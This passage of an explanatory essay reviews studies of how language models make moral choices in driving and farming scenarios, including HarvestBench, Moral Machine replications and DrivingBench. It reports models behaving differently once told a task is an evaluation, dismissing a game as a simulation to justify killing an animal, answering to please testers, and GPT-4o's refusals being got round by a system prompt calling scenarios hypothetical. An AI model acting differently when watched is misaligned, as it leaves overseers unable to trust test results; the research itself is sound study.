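*HarvestBench* is a preprint, and most of its authors work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to take animals into account. Advocacy is an open aim of this line of work. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* describes a related public leaderboard as a way to put pressure on AI companies. A program counts the dead animals in *HarvestBench*, so the group's sympathies can't affect the totals, though they may have influenced the design. The researchers published the leftover Controls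 section and its effect, which weakens their ranking of the mid-table models.

The models may have behaved as they did because the task was a game. Several wrote that it was a simulation, and DeepSeek once used this to justify killing an animal. When the researchers told the models that the shift was an evaluation, Sonnet's kill rate fell from 19.0% to 10.1%, while Haiku's didn't change significantly.

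The results exclude two other models because they often gave no answer. A content filter blocked Claude Opus 5's reply in 26.5% of its encounters with animals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite returned nothing in 22.7%. Excluding them is reasonable for a comparison of choices. In a vehicle, failing to answer in about a quarter of encounters with animals would be a serious fault, and someone would have to decide what the vehicle does when there is no answer.

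In the game, the model also reads the word "pig" beside what it would give up by sparing the animal, while a car first has to find the pig in a camera image. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* (Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier CaML test without that help. A model books tickets for a customer, and nothing in the request mentions that an elephant ride or a bullfight harms animals. CaML reported that every frontier model it tested booked the harmful option more often than not. Of the four models given both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best as a travel agent and worst in the tractor game. A model that goes round a pig when offered the choice may therefore fail to account for the pig when nobody mentions it.

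### Language models and the Moral Machine

Other researchers give language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas and compare the answers with those of the website's visitors. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, did this with 75 model configurations. The smallest had 0.27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest had a trillion. Takemoto generated 10,000 dilemmas and calculated each model's preference on the same nine factors. The distance between a model and people is then

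$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

where *m_k* is the model's preference on factor *k* and *h_k* is the human average. Larger models were closer to people, but the distance fell slowly, in proportion to *S*<sup>−0.10</sup> for a model of size *S*. Ten times as many parameters reduced it by about 21%, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as many (2¹⁰). Models that reasoned before answering were also closer, especially small ones. Size accounted for about half of the variation, and Takemoto had to use published estimates of size for the commercial models.

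Takemoto treats a smaller distance from the human averages as better moral judgment and suggests larger or reasoning models for safety-critical uses. But those averages include preferences that a car may not lawfully act on. Visitors' preference for sparing the young was 0.49, so a model that ignored age, as German law requires, and matched people on everything else would be 0.49 away. A model that instead spared the young almost every time, with a preference of 0.98, would be just as far away, so a designer couldn't distinguish the two models by distance alone.

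Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to change a model's values instead. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 400 worked examples of a two-player prisoner's dilemma. One version learned to maximise its own payoff. The other learned to maximise

$$u=(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y)+\kappa\,\pi(x,x),\qquad \kappa=0.5$$

Here *π(x, y)* is the model's payoff when it plays *x* and the other player's expected move is *y*. The second term is the model's payoff if the other player made the same move as it does. This is a simple version of Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

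Lu and colleagues then asked both versions, and the original GPT-4o, some of the questions that Bonnefon and colleagues had put to people. All three answered in every session that the moral choice was to sacrifice one passenger for ten pedestrians, so this question didn't distinguish the selfish version from the moral one. The two versions differed in how they rated their likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The selfish version gave a rating of 87.5 out of 100 with a coworker on board, but only 20 with a family member. The moral version gave about 66 in both cases.

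The researchers regard the drop to 20 as self-interest. But a selfish buyer would want a car that protects its passengers, and the selfish version put its likelihood of buying one at zero when a family member was on board. The average of 20 is also misleading, because the model probably jumped between extremes in its 200 sessions. The standard deviation was 40.1, which is what 160 answers of 0 and 40 answers of 100 would produce. A car whose priorities changed like this from one trip to the next would be hard to approve.

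### Why stated answers may not predict driving

GPT-4o often refused to answer these dilemmas at first. Lu and colleagues got it to answer by stating in the system prompt that the scenarios were hypothetical and nobody would be harmed. *HarvestBench* instead told its models to act as though the consequences were real. A few lines of text moved Terra's kill rate from 0.4% to 100%, so a model's answer under one prompt is weak evidence of what it would do under another.

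Language models' answers about animals can even suggest the opposite of how they act. Brazilek and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models justified harm to farmed animals more readily than harm to other animals, yet every model in *HarvestBench* killed wild animals more often. The two studies group animals differently, so their results are only roughly comparable. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark*, which examines a question-and-answer test of attitudes to animals, warns that models may change their answers to please the questioner or because they detect a test.

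A dilemma in text also gives the model facts that a car must detect. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* describes tests of 12 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on more than 20,000 questions about driving. The models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or the wording of the question, especially when the image was degraded or missing. Such a model could correctly say that a car should brake for a child without detecting the child in front of the car.

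*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on driving. It had four general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla round a course of cones in a car park. A model could request camera images, set the steering and speed for a short time, or stop. The car could keep moving while the model generated its next command. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain’t Waymo* (Walford, 2026) reports that the researchers capped the speed at about 8 mph and that a person sat ready to brake.

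OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the 134.7 m course on its second attempt in 5 minutes and 22 seconds, averaging 0.42 m/s, about a third of walking pace. The attempt cost $7.74, or about $57 a kilometre, according to Ramabadran and colleagues' leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way round at best, Grok 4.6 got 11% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 6%.

The course had no animals or dilemmas, so it doesn't test anyone's values. But Ramabadran and colleagues found that the framing of the task and the format of the car's data together determined whether a model would drive or refuse. Wording can evidently affect a model's behaviour in a real car as well as in a game. A model that struggles to steer between cones at walking pace can't yet carry out a considered choice between two pedestrians, even if it can describe one.

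### What steers production cars in late 2026

Carmakers mostly use general-purpose language models to talk to drivers rather than to choose a trajectory. National Law Review's *Auto AI Moves from Pilot to Production* reports that they are building frontier models into in-vehicle assistants. Walford notes that Waymo and Tesla rely on purpose-built systems and that the *DrivingBench* researchers don't propose using a chatbot to drive commuters.

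Some companies are developing models that keep part of a language model's general knowledge but are trained further for driving. The British company Wayve has tested a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces driving commands. Wayve and the carmaker Stellantis have demonstrated supervised hands-free driving in a Fiat and a Maserati, but Walford's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026) describes both cars as development prototypes. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), described in its title as an initial step, reports that a small vision-language model kept nearly all of its general knowledge after training on driving data.

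The chipmaker NVIDIA is closer to a product. Its Alpamayo 2 Edge is a reasoning model with 2 billion parameters, designed to run on a computer inside the car and to interpret the scene and plan the car's motion ten times a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m between updates. This update rate is fast enough for ordinary planning but leaves little time for the kind of reasoning that protected animals in *HarvestBench*. Volvo plans to use NVIDIA's driving software in future cars, and the ride-hailing company Bolt intends to start collecting data for its robotaxis in Madrid in 2027.

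Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, developed with NVIDIA, is due to reach selected drivers in California in December 2026, Walford reports. It is a driver-assistance system, so the driver remains responsible. NVIDIA doesn't specify in its announcement whether a language-based model plans the car's path.

Models of this kind may also not receive moral instructions in words. A model that turns camera images into a trajectory may get its priorities entirely from training, in which case the findings about system prompts wouldn't apply directly. If carmakers add a system prompt, most of it will presumably cover lanes, speeds and controls, which could weaken the effect of a sentence about moral conduct.
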